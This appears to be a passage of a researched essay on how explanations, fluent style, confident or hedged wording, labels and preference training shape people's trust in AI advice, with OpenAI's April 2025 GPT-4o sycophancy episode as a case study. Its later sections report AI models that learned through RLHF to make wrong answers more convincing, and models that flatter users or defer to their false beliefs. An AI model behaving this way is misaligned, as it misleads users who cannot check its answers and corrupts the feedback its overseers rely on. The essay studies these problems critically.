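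| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answers. On a seven-point scale, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and those of wrong answers 5.51.

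### When extra trust makes decisions worse

Accepting more advice is often good. Take a yes/no task, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. Suppose that explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice from 80% to 90%.

If the AI is right 80 times in 100, a person without explanations makes 68 correct decisions, 64 by accepting right advice and 4 by rejecting wrong advice. Explanations raise the total to 74 (72 + 2). If the AI is right only 40 times in 100, explanations lower the total from 44 (32 + 12) to 42 (36 + 6).

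More generally, let p be the share of the AI's answers that are right. If explanations raise acceptance of right answers by a and of wrong answers by b, the share of correct decisions changes by

p·a − (1 − p)·b

If explanations add as many correct decisions when the AI is right as they remove when it is wrong, they help overall when the AI is right more than half the time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong, so they would have helped overall as long as Theta was right more than about 30% of the time. Theta was right 50% of the time, and explanations raised the overall share of correct decisions from 44.5% to 47.7%. Today's assistants are right far more than 50% of the time on most factual questions. If people react to them as they did to Theta, explanations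 probably lead to more correct decisions on average.

The average can hide a loss because some mistakes are expensive. When the AI is right 80 times in 100, explanations lead people to accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones. If following right advice saves the landlady £50 and following wrong advice costs her £300, she gains £400 and loses £600. The extra trust leaves her worse off whenever a wrong answer costs more than four times what a right one saves.

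The outcome also depends on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have taken the ten extra questions to a solicitor who is right 95 times in 100, the explanations have led her to take worse advice, although she saves the fees.

Extra trust therefore harms decisions if the AI is less accurate than the user's alternative, if its mistakes do enough harm to outweigh the additional right answers, or if acceptance rises mainly for wrong advice. A company that tracks only how often users accept its product's answers cannot tell whether any of these conditions holds. In the example, acceptance rises from 80% to 90% whether the AI is right 80 or 40 times in 100.

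A high acceptance rate also limits how much a person's own judgment can improve the results, as Jakubik and colleagues point out. If an AI is right 80 times in 100, someone who accepts 80 of its answers could reject exactly the 20 wrong ones and get everything right. Someone who accepts 90 must accept at least 10 wrong answers, and so can get at most 90 right.

In a pilot study, 121 people decided whether to approve loans with advice from an AI that was correct in 8 of 12 cases. Without explanations, people accepted 62.0% of its wrong recommendations. When the AI also showed the profit or loss it predicted from each choice, they accepted 70.9%, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). They also accepted more of its correct recommendations, and the share of correct decisions stayed at about 66%.

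### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people don't inevitably follow an AI that explains itself. In their account, people choose between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by doing it themselves or by checking the AI's answer. Relying on the AI takes almost no effort, but the person then repeats its mistakes. People weigh the effort of engaging against what a right answer is worth to them, often without realizing it.

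Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone, and that the explanations in earlier experiments did not do this. For example, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients takes about as much work as estimating them from a photograph of the food, so people had little reason to use the list.

A rough calculation for the landlady shows how the same account can explain both good and bad effects. The fluent assistant is wrong 12 times in 100. If a mistake costs her £300, a check that catches every mistake is worth £36 per question. She wouldn't pay a solicitor £100 for it, but she might spend ten minutes with an official guide. A link to the right paragraph of the guide would make checking quicker, so she would check more. Two paragraphs of confident reasoning might instead convince her that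 the assistant is wrong only 2 times in 100. A check would then seem worth only £6, so she would check less.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was correct, and a simulated AI suggested one. Its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

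The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in small ones (10 by 10). Highlighted paths made no clear difference at either size, but they reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), which were the hardest to solve alone.

In the second study, 170 new participants received the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and they did no better than people with no explanation. The third study made mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this path accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group was very small.

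The fourth study varied the reward for a right answer. Its 114 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent. In the fifth, 76 people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, they would give up about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a list of directions.

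This last result counts against the claim that firms earn more from looking reliable than from being reliable. People disliked the designs that made them think harder about calories, but they were willing to pay for an explanation that made checking easier. A company could profitably offer such explanations wherever users notice that they make checking easier.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond mazes. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but the landlady needs legal training to see that a statute does not apply to her tenancy. For her, checking the explanation may take as much work as researching the question from scratch. Vasconcelos and colleagues also removed features that might raise trust. They called the system only "the AI", presented its answers as suggestions and gave it no human-like traits. A company selling an assistant has an incentive to add such features.

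### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Explanations were most helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones when they exposed a mistake or made it easy to find. Empty reasons and extra length mostly made people trust the answers more.

Contradictions in an explanation can reveal a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues obtained for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions were accidental, so the comparison rests on only three questions. A company that trained its model to contradict itself less, without making it more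 accurate, would make its mistakes harder to notice.

Links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6, though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

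These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they still made people more confident in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' protective effect. Whether a company should add one depends on how reliable its assistant is. Based on the acceptance rates in the table above, when the assistant is right half the time, people decide correctly slightly more often with sources alone (52.6%) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the assistant were right 90% of the time, they would decide correctly more often with both (74%) than with sources alone (69%).

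*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that users could not easily solve themselves. High-school graduates judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The study is very small, with 25 people for each kind of explanation.

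| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The figures only partly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help them judge. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it did help people judge. People who saw no explanation judged worst. Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than roughly 14 points could easily be due to chance, including the 7-point drop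 in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments are promising but need a much larger test.

Participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind, although a different model had written them after the fact. The full reasoning text, which DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering, scored lowest at 56.5%.

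An explanation can also convey how sure the model is. Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. With these explanations, people judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because people who doubted the model still didn't know the right answer, as in the dot-counting experiment. Such a warning would help the landlady if she could then ask someone else.

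In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose largely abandoning after-the-fact explanations of complex models for users. They argue that an explanation simple enough for users to follow cannot be faithful to such a model, and that experts should test and certify the model's performance instead. They note that doctors have used acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. The argument is persuasive for credence goods such as legal advice, where users cannot check the reasons anyway, but weaker for tasks like the mazes, where a good explanation lets users catch mistakes themselves.

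Satisfaction surveys may not reveal which explanations are useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. A third received no explanations, a third received empty ones, and a third received explanations of what made one age better than another. In a later test without help, people given the useful explanations made smaller errors than those given the empty ones, and earned higher bonuses than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, so a company that relied on such ratings would have no reason to spend more on the useful ones.

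## Confident tone, fluent language and brand labels

Unlike an explanation, fluent language, a confident tone and a familiar brand give the landlady nothing to check. A company can change any of them without changing the answer. This also makes their effects convenient to study, because a researcher can keep the answer the same, change only the wording or the label, and see what people believe or do.

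### Fluency

Communication researchers at Radboud University tested chatbots that gave correct or incorrect answers in either fluent or plain language. According to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

Despite the equal ratings, users may have noticed some of the errors, lowering their ratings for those and raising them for style. Whether they did hardly matters to a company deciding how to spend its budget, because fluent prose made up for wrong answers either way, at least in people's ratings.

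The trust that fluent speech earns may also fade with use. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), 56 people did a task with a voice assistant that either spoke smoothly or hesitated with "uh" and "um". They rated its competence and dependability before and after the task. Ratings of the smooth speaker fell significantly, while those of the hesitant one barely changed. Perhaps smooth speech raised expectations that the assistant then failed to meet. If so, smooth speech worked best before people had used the product, which is when customers decide whether to buy it.

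### Conversational style

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a chatty manner makes false information more credible. The 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

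People were more likely to believe the highly conversational version of the chatbot. Liao and Sundar argue that this happens because a personable chatbot weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. McVerry gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it may be small.

The experiment also varied the help people had in judging the answers. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, others could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such help. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Those who clicked voluntarily may have been more skeptical to begin with, so the compulsory button is the fairer test. Because every answer was false, the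 experiment couldn't show whether checking a correct answer would have raised trust in the assistant, which matters to a seller.

Different kinds of friendliness affect users differently. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot to help with it, and found that politeness made them less likely to believe the chatbot's fabrications. Fanny Lalot studied a chatbot that addressed people by name and referred to earlier conversations. According to the German science news service idw, participants judged it more benevolent and competent than an impersonal one. They were also more willing to use it and to share personal information with it, but they did not trust it significantly more overall. A company that wants people to use its product and share information with it may therefore profit from personalization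 even if it does not increase trust.

A conversation also gives an assistant room to argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live chats with a static hint that only named an answer as correct. The chats changed people's minds substantially more often. Flattery was the tactic most closely correlated with success across conversations, but it may not have caused that success. Because the chats contained arguments that the hint lacked, the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from style.

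### Words of certainty and doubt

Expressed confidence should be the most useful of these cues if it matches how likely an answer is to be right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express confidence in words and how people interpret those words.

Researchers gave nine models available in 2023 a set of 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompts asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers contained words of certainty and 14% contained words of doubt. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. Newer models answer such questions far more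 accurately and may express doubt differently, so these rates may not apply to them.

The experiment with people is less likely to be out of date. Twenty-five participants saw trivia questions about little-known capitals and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened confidently, with words such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

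People treat a statement without any sign of doubt as a confident one, so a company can get most of the benefit of a confident tone just by leaving doubt out of its assistant's answers. The 90% figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording, because participants had nothing else to judge by and looking up the answer had no downside for them.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran a more realistic test, in which 404 people answered medical questions with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

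The wording that helped people decide also made them think less of the product, which is a problem for sellers. *Der Einfluss von Unsicherheitsmarkern* ("The influence of uncertainty markers"), a University of Vienna thesis, found that people had less trust in chatbots that phrased their answers tentatively, in the German subjunctive, but were not significantly more likely to check the answers against the source text.

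### When hedging makes people reject good advice

Hedges can also cause underreliance, because people reject hedged answers whether they are right or wrong. The harm depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose the landlady behaves like the participants in the trivia experiment and accepts 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones. She asks the fluent assistant 100 questions, and it gets 88 right and 12 wrong. As before, following a right answer saves her £50, following a wrong one costs her £300, and rejecting an answer changes nothing.

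| How the assistant hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79 | 11 | £720 |
| On 20 answers, 8 of them wrong | 70 | 4 | £2,160 |
| On 20 answers chosen at random | 65 | 9 | £592 |
| On every answer | 9 | 1 | £80 |

Well-placed hedges triple her gain, even though she loses about ten right answers because of them. Random hedges leave her slightly worse off than no hedges, and an assistant that hedges everything is almost useless to her. These figures are invented, apart from the 90% and the 10%, but they illustrate that hedging helps when it is calibrated, which is why "more humility" is a poor instruction to give a developer.

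A company that counted only accepted answers would miss the difference between good and random hedging, because the landlady accepts 74 answers in both cases. She accepts 90 when the assistant never hedges.

People can evidently use an AI's statement of confidence when it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Campagner and Cabitza, 2026), 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI that displayed either well-calibrated or badly calibrated numerical confidence scores. The well-calibrated scores significantly improved their decisions.

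### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

An assistant that never expresses doubt may also change how sure people are of themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested this with 3,132 participants. People answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that the AI's training text was unlikely to mention, and it answered wrongly almost every time.

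In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The second experiment used prerecorded wrong answers, in case technical failures had affected the first. The figures were 44% and 3%.

The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

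| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Without the AI, people's confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With it, their confidence rose to 75.9 while their accuracy fell to 10%. Since people with the AI got fewer questions right than people without it, the wrong advice must have led some of them to give up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

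Payment helped a little. Paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, and answered more questions correctly. But by the table's figures, paid participants who could consult the AI would still lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents without it.

In the fourth experiment, a note before every question repeated the payment rule, but the results did not change much. People who could consult the AI declined 2% of the questions without payment and 8% with it, while paid participants who had no AI declined 41%. In the fifth, the wrong answer appeared on screen whether or not people asked for it, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. Unpaid participants who saw it got 7% of the questions right, compared with 27% for those who did not.

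Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether a wrong answer was available, not how confidently the AI expressed it, so the effect might have been the same if the AI had hedged. Showing another group the same wrong answers with hedges would answer that question. The AI was also wrong far more often than a commercial assistant would be. Three more capable models the researchers tried were frequently right on five of the six questions. People used to assistants that answer such questions correctly had some reason to believe this one.

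Confidence also rises when advice is mostly helpful. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged 40 claims before and after reading AI advice that followed one of eight rhetorical patterns. The best pattern raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points, and average accuracy after advice was 72%. People became more confident under all eight patterns, but their accuracy improved significantly under only five. Only some of the added confidence was therefore justified, and people had no obvious way to tell whether theirs was.

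### Labels and brand names

The evidence that labels work is weak. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a text about guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Both groups then read three short stories, identical except for the label, in which a car's AI helped a driver with planning, parking or steering.

The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI or held it accountable, or to how confident they would feel driving or learning to drive with it. On a five-point scale, the two groups' averages never differed by more than 0.08. People who read "trustworthy" rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, but the label showed no effect on six other questions about accepting it or on the total score.

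Two positive results out of 13 tests are weak evidence. If the label had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more would still come out positive about one time in seven. The experiment also had no group without a label, so it compares one flattering word with another and cannot show whether either is better than none. Reading a story about a car is also very different from sitting in one. A driver deciding whether to take her hands off the wheel might give the label more thought, or might ignore it and watch the road.

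The evidence on brand names is thinner still. A direct test would show people identical answers, some under the name of a famous AI company and some under an invented name, and count how many wrong answers they accepted under each. There seems to be little published work of this kind on AI assistants. Sales figures are no substitute, since a famous company may have more customers because its product is better. It is plausible that a brand can make people accept wrong answers, but this has not been established.

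The nearest evidence concerns whether the adviser is a human or a machine, as in the stock-forecasting study, where people overvalued an algorithm's advice. In another of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A record of being right also helped an AI adviser more than the same record helped a human one. But the AI and the humans wrote their own arguments, so some of the 18-point gap may reflect differences in those arguments rather than people's beliefs about who was advising them.

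### Whether experience corrects the first impression

In most of these experiments, people encounter an unfamiliar system once, whereas the landlady may use the same assistant for years. If people learn from experience, the effect of a cue should fade.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants first answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general facts. The questions were chosen to be hard, and people in a trial run got only 47% right with two options to choose from. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, one version of the AI always argued for the right answer, one did so half the time and one always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much influence the AI had by then.

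When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues found no real difference between the two. People generally began with high trust and reduced it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They could tell little from the arguments themselves, as the advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if participants were already confident in their own answers.

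People can also penalize an AI for false confidence once they learn the right answer. In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds of the trivia game, with feedback after each. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. During the first 20 rounds, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers in one version and unsure of five right ones in another. After that, the confidence it expressed was accurate in both versions.

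If half the answers were right, a player who always followed the wording would finish with 20 points out of a possible 25 in either version. Players scored lower in both versions while the wording was misleading. But only those who had used the overconfident AI kept scoring lower after its wording became accurate, presumably because they no longer believed it when it expressed confidence. The result needs repeating because each version had only 25 people, but it suggests that overconfidence harms a company more than excessive caution does, provided that users find out.

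That condition is hard to meet with real assistants, because they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Even if someone told the landlady the correct answer after every question, there would be a 53% chance that the fluent assistant had made no mistakes after five questions, and an 82% chance that the curt one had made none. After 50 questions, she could expect to have seen six mistakes from the fluent assistant and two from the curt one. That would be enough to make her suspect a difference, but few landladies would have that many legal questions to ask.

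## How user ratings and usage targets shape what AI products become

A company that makes a fluent AI assistant hears from millions of users, but most of them cannot check the assistant's answers. The company therefore mainly learns from their reactions how good the answers seemed, not how often they were wrong. It then trains the next version on those reactions and partly relies on them when deciding whether to release it.

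### From one comparison to a new model

Preference training begins with a question and two answers to it. Someone picks the better answer, either a paid rater or a user who sees both on the screen. Engineers collect many such choices and train a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

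P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. The gap between two scores is measured in *log-odds*, so a lead of 1 makes answer A about 2.7 times as likely to win as to lose, a 73% chance. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The data show which answer won but not why, so the score mixes accuracy with style and anything else that influenced the raters.

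Suppose the assistant can answer the landlady's question about the deposit with either a plain, correct reply or a polished one that wrongly tells her she may keep the money. The mistake lowers the polished reply's log-odds of winning a comparison by 0.2, and its style raises them by 0.6. With a net advantage of 0.4, it wins about 60% of comparisons. Without the advantage in style, it would win 45%.

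Suppose a serious mistake lowers the polished reply's log-odds of winning by 2.0 among raters who spot it and has no effect on the rest. If one rater in ten spots it, the average penalty is only 0.2, and the polished reply still wins about 60% of comparisons. It loses its majority only when about a third of raters spot the mistake.

Engineers next train the assistant itself. It writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying too far from how the model wrote before, because it may otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well. In the standard version of this method, fully successful training multiplies the odds of the polished reply by e^(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. An assistant that began by giving each reply half the time would end up as follows:

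| Strength of the penalty (β) | Polished reply given |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% of the time |
| 0.2 | 88% of the time |
| 0.1 | 98% of the time |

If 60% of raters prefer one kind of reply and 40% prefer the plain one, the product can therefore end up giving the majority's choice almost every time, even to people who prefer the plain reply.

Companies train AI models to do more than please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things that its training rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The result depends on how much weight each has. Suppose a correctness score puts a plain reply ahead of a polished one by 0.5, and a user-feedback score puts the polished one ahead by 1.0. If feedback has 20% of the weight and correctness has the rest, the plain reply leads by 0.2. If feedback has 40%, the polished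 reply leads by 0.1.

Before releasing a new version, a company usually runs an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they use the product. A landlady who gets wrong advice about a tenant's deposit may well press thumbs-up and come back the next day, because the dispute with her tenant is months away.

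Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is a general problem when people ask AI for advice about their lives. The results that matter, such as regret or progress towards a goal, appear days or weeks later. Companies rarely measure them, so they train on feedback that is plentiful and immediate. Usage-based pricing and targets for keeping customers add to the problem by rewarding more conversation, even when the user would be better off with less. *Position* argues for a different kind of product and does not measure how strong these pressures are.

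### What raters reward

For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo used language models to write answers that varied in assertiveness. Raters perceived fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. Their overall preferences reflected most kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual errors. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made models more assertive.

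A year later, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how such training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's ability to catch mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models answered questions about long texts and wrote short programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. The training did not make the models better at either task, but it made their wrong answers more convincing, even though nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

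In the deposit example, fewer raters would spot the mistake after each round of training, so the next round of ratings would penalize mistakes even less.

Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and developers have since found ways to train models for some tasks without relying on human ratings. For example, they can reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, regardless of what anyone thinks of the code. Most legal advice can't be tested this way, so companies still depend on somebody's judgment of it.

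*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports earlier findings that people's recorded preferences can favor answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful. A reward model trained on such preferences will give higher scores to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users beyond what the facts warrant.

### Votes on public leaderboards

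Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from these votes. Hiding the names keeps brands from influencing the votes, but anything else visitors see in the answers can still influence them. Companies cite a high rank when they launch a model, which gives them a reason to aim for votes directly.

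*Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web and cite what they find. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Real, relevant links helped people reject wrong answers from the fictional assistant Theta, but a company that wants votes has less reason to make sure its links are real and relevant.

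The site's operators introduced *style control* in 2024 to separate presentation from content. They added measures of style to the formula, such as the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The calculation estimates how much each feature affects the votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. If it worked perfectly in the deposit example, it would attribute the 0.6 to style and leave the polished reply 0.2 behind. Length affected votes much more than the other features did, and some small models that wrote long answers fell in the ranking.

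Style control can adjust only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Headings are easy to count, but a confident tone or a compliment to the user is harder to measure and may still affect the score. The adjustment can also overcorrect when a model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, since some of the votes that the formula attributes to length were for content.

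*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, identified another way to raise a score without improving the product. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each one's score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The large companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to tune their models to its visitors' tastes. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

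The rankings still have some value, because people notice many mistakes and a model that fails at the task will usually lose the vote. Votes are least informative about answers that visitors cannot check.

### Training a model to be warm

A company may also choose to make its assistant friendlier, independent of user ratings. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher tested how this affects accuracy in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025). They trained five models to give warmer answers, then asked them questions that included factual and medical ones. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer versions were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

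The same models did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the friendlier product was just as good.

Naveed and Fain found the same blind spot when they changed only a model's instructions. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the accuracy-first version to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate, the mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and criticize gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The fourth version had no special instructions.

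Each version answered general-knowledge questions. In a separate test, each version answered questions that invite common misconceptions, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after pressure from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
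| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The four versions look equally reliable when tested on general knowledge. The second test shows differences between them because it includes someone the model can please. A landlady who says she is sure she can keep the deposit applies some of the same pressure, probably without realizing it.

Even the version without special instructions often deferred to the user. On one set of questions about research on language, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version. Each question had two possible answers, so a model that ignored the user's view would have agreed with it about half the time.

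### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how user feedback led to a bad release. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the shift in weight that put the polished reply ahead in the earlier example. A few days before publishing this account, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term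 feedback".

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The main warning came from employees whose job was to talk to each new model and judge how it behaved, some of whom said the update felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

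Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure within the company. Engineers had made many versions of the ChatGPT update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language.

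*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025) traces the problem further back, to how GPT-4o was trained. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and training on those choices accounted for much of GPT-4o's popularity. Early versions that relied heavily on them showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that too much of this training could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's success led engineers to keep using it. Like the firm with two things to improve, OpenAI invested in the one that users rewarded.

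Data on daily returns doesn't show whether users came back for help or for praise. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return because ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This must often be true, as few people keep using a tool that fails them.

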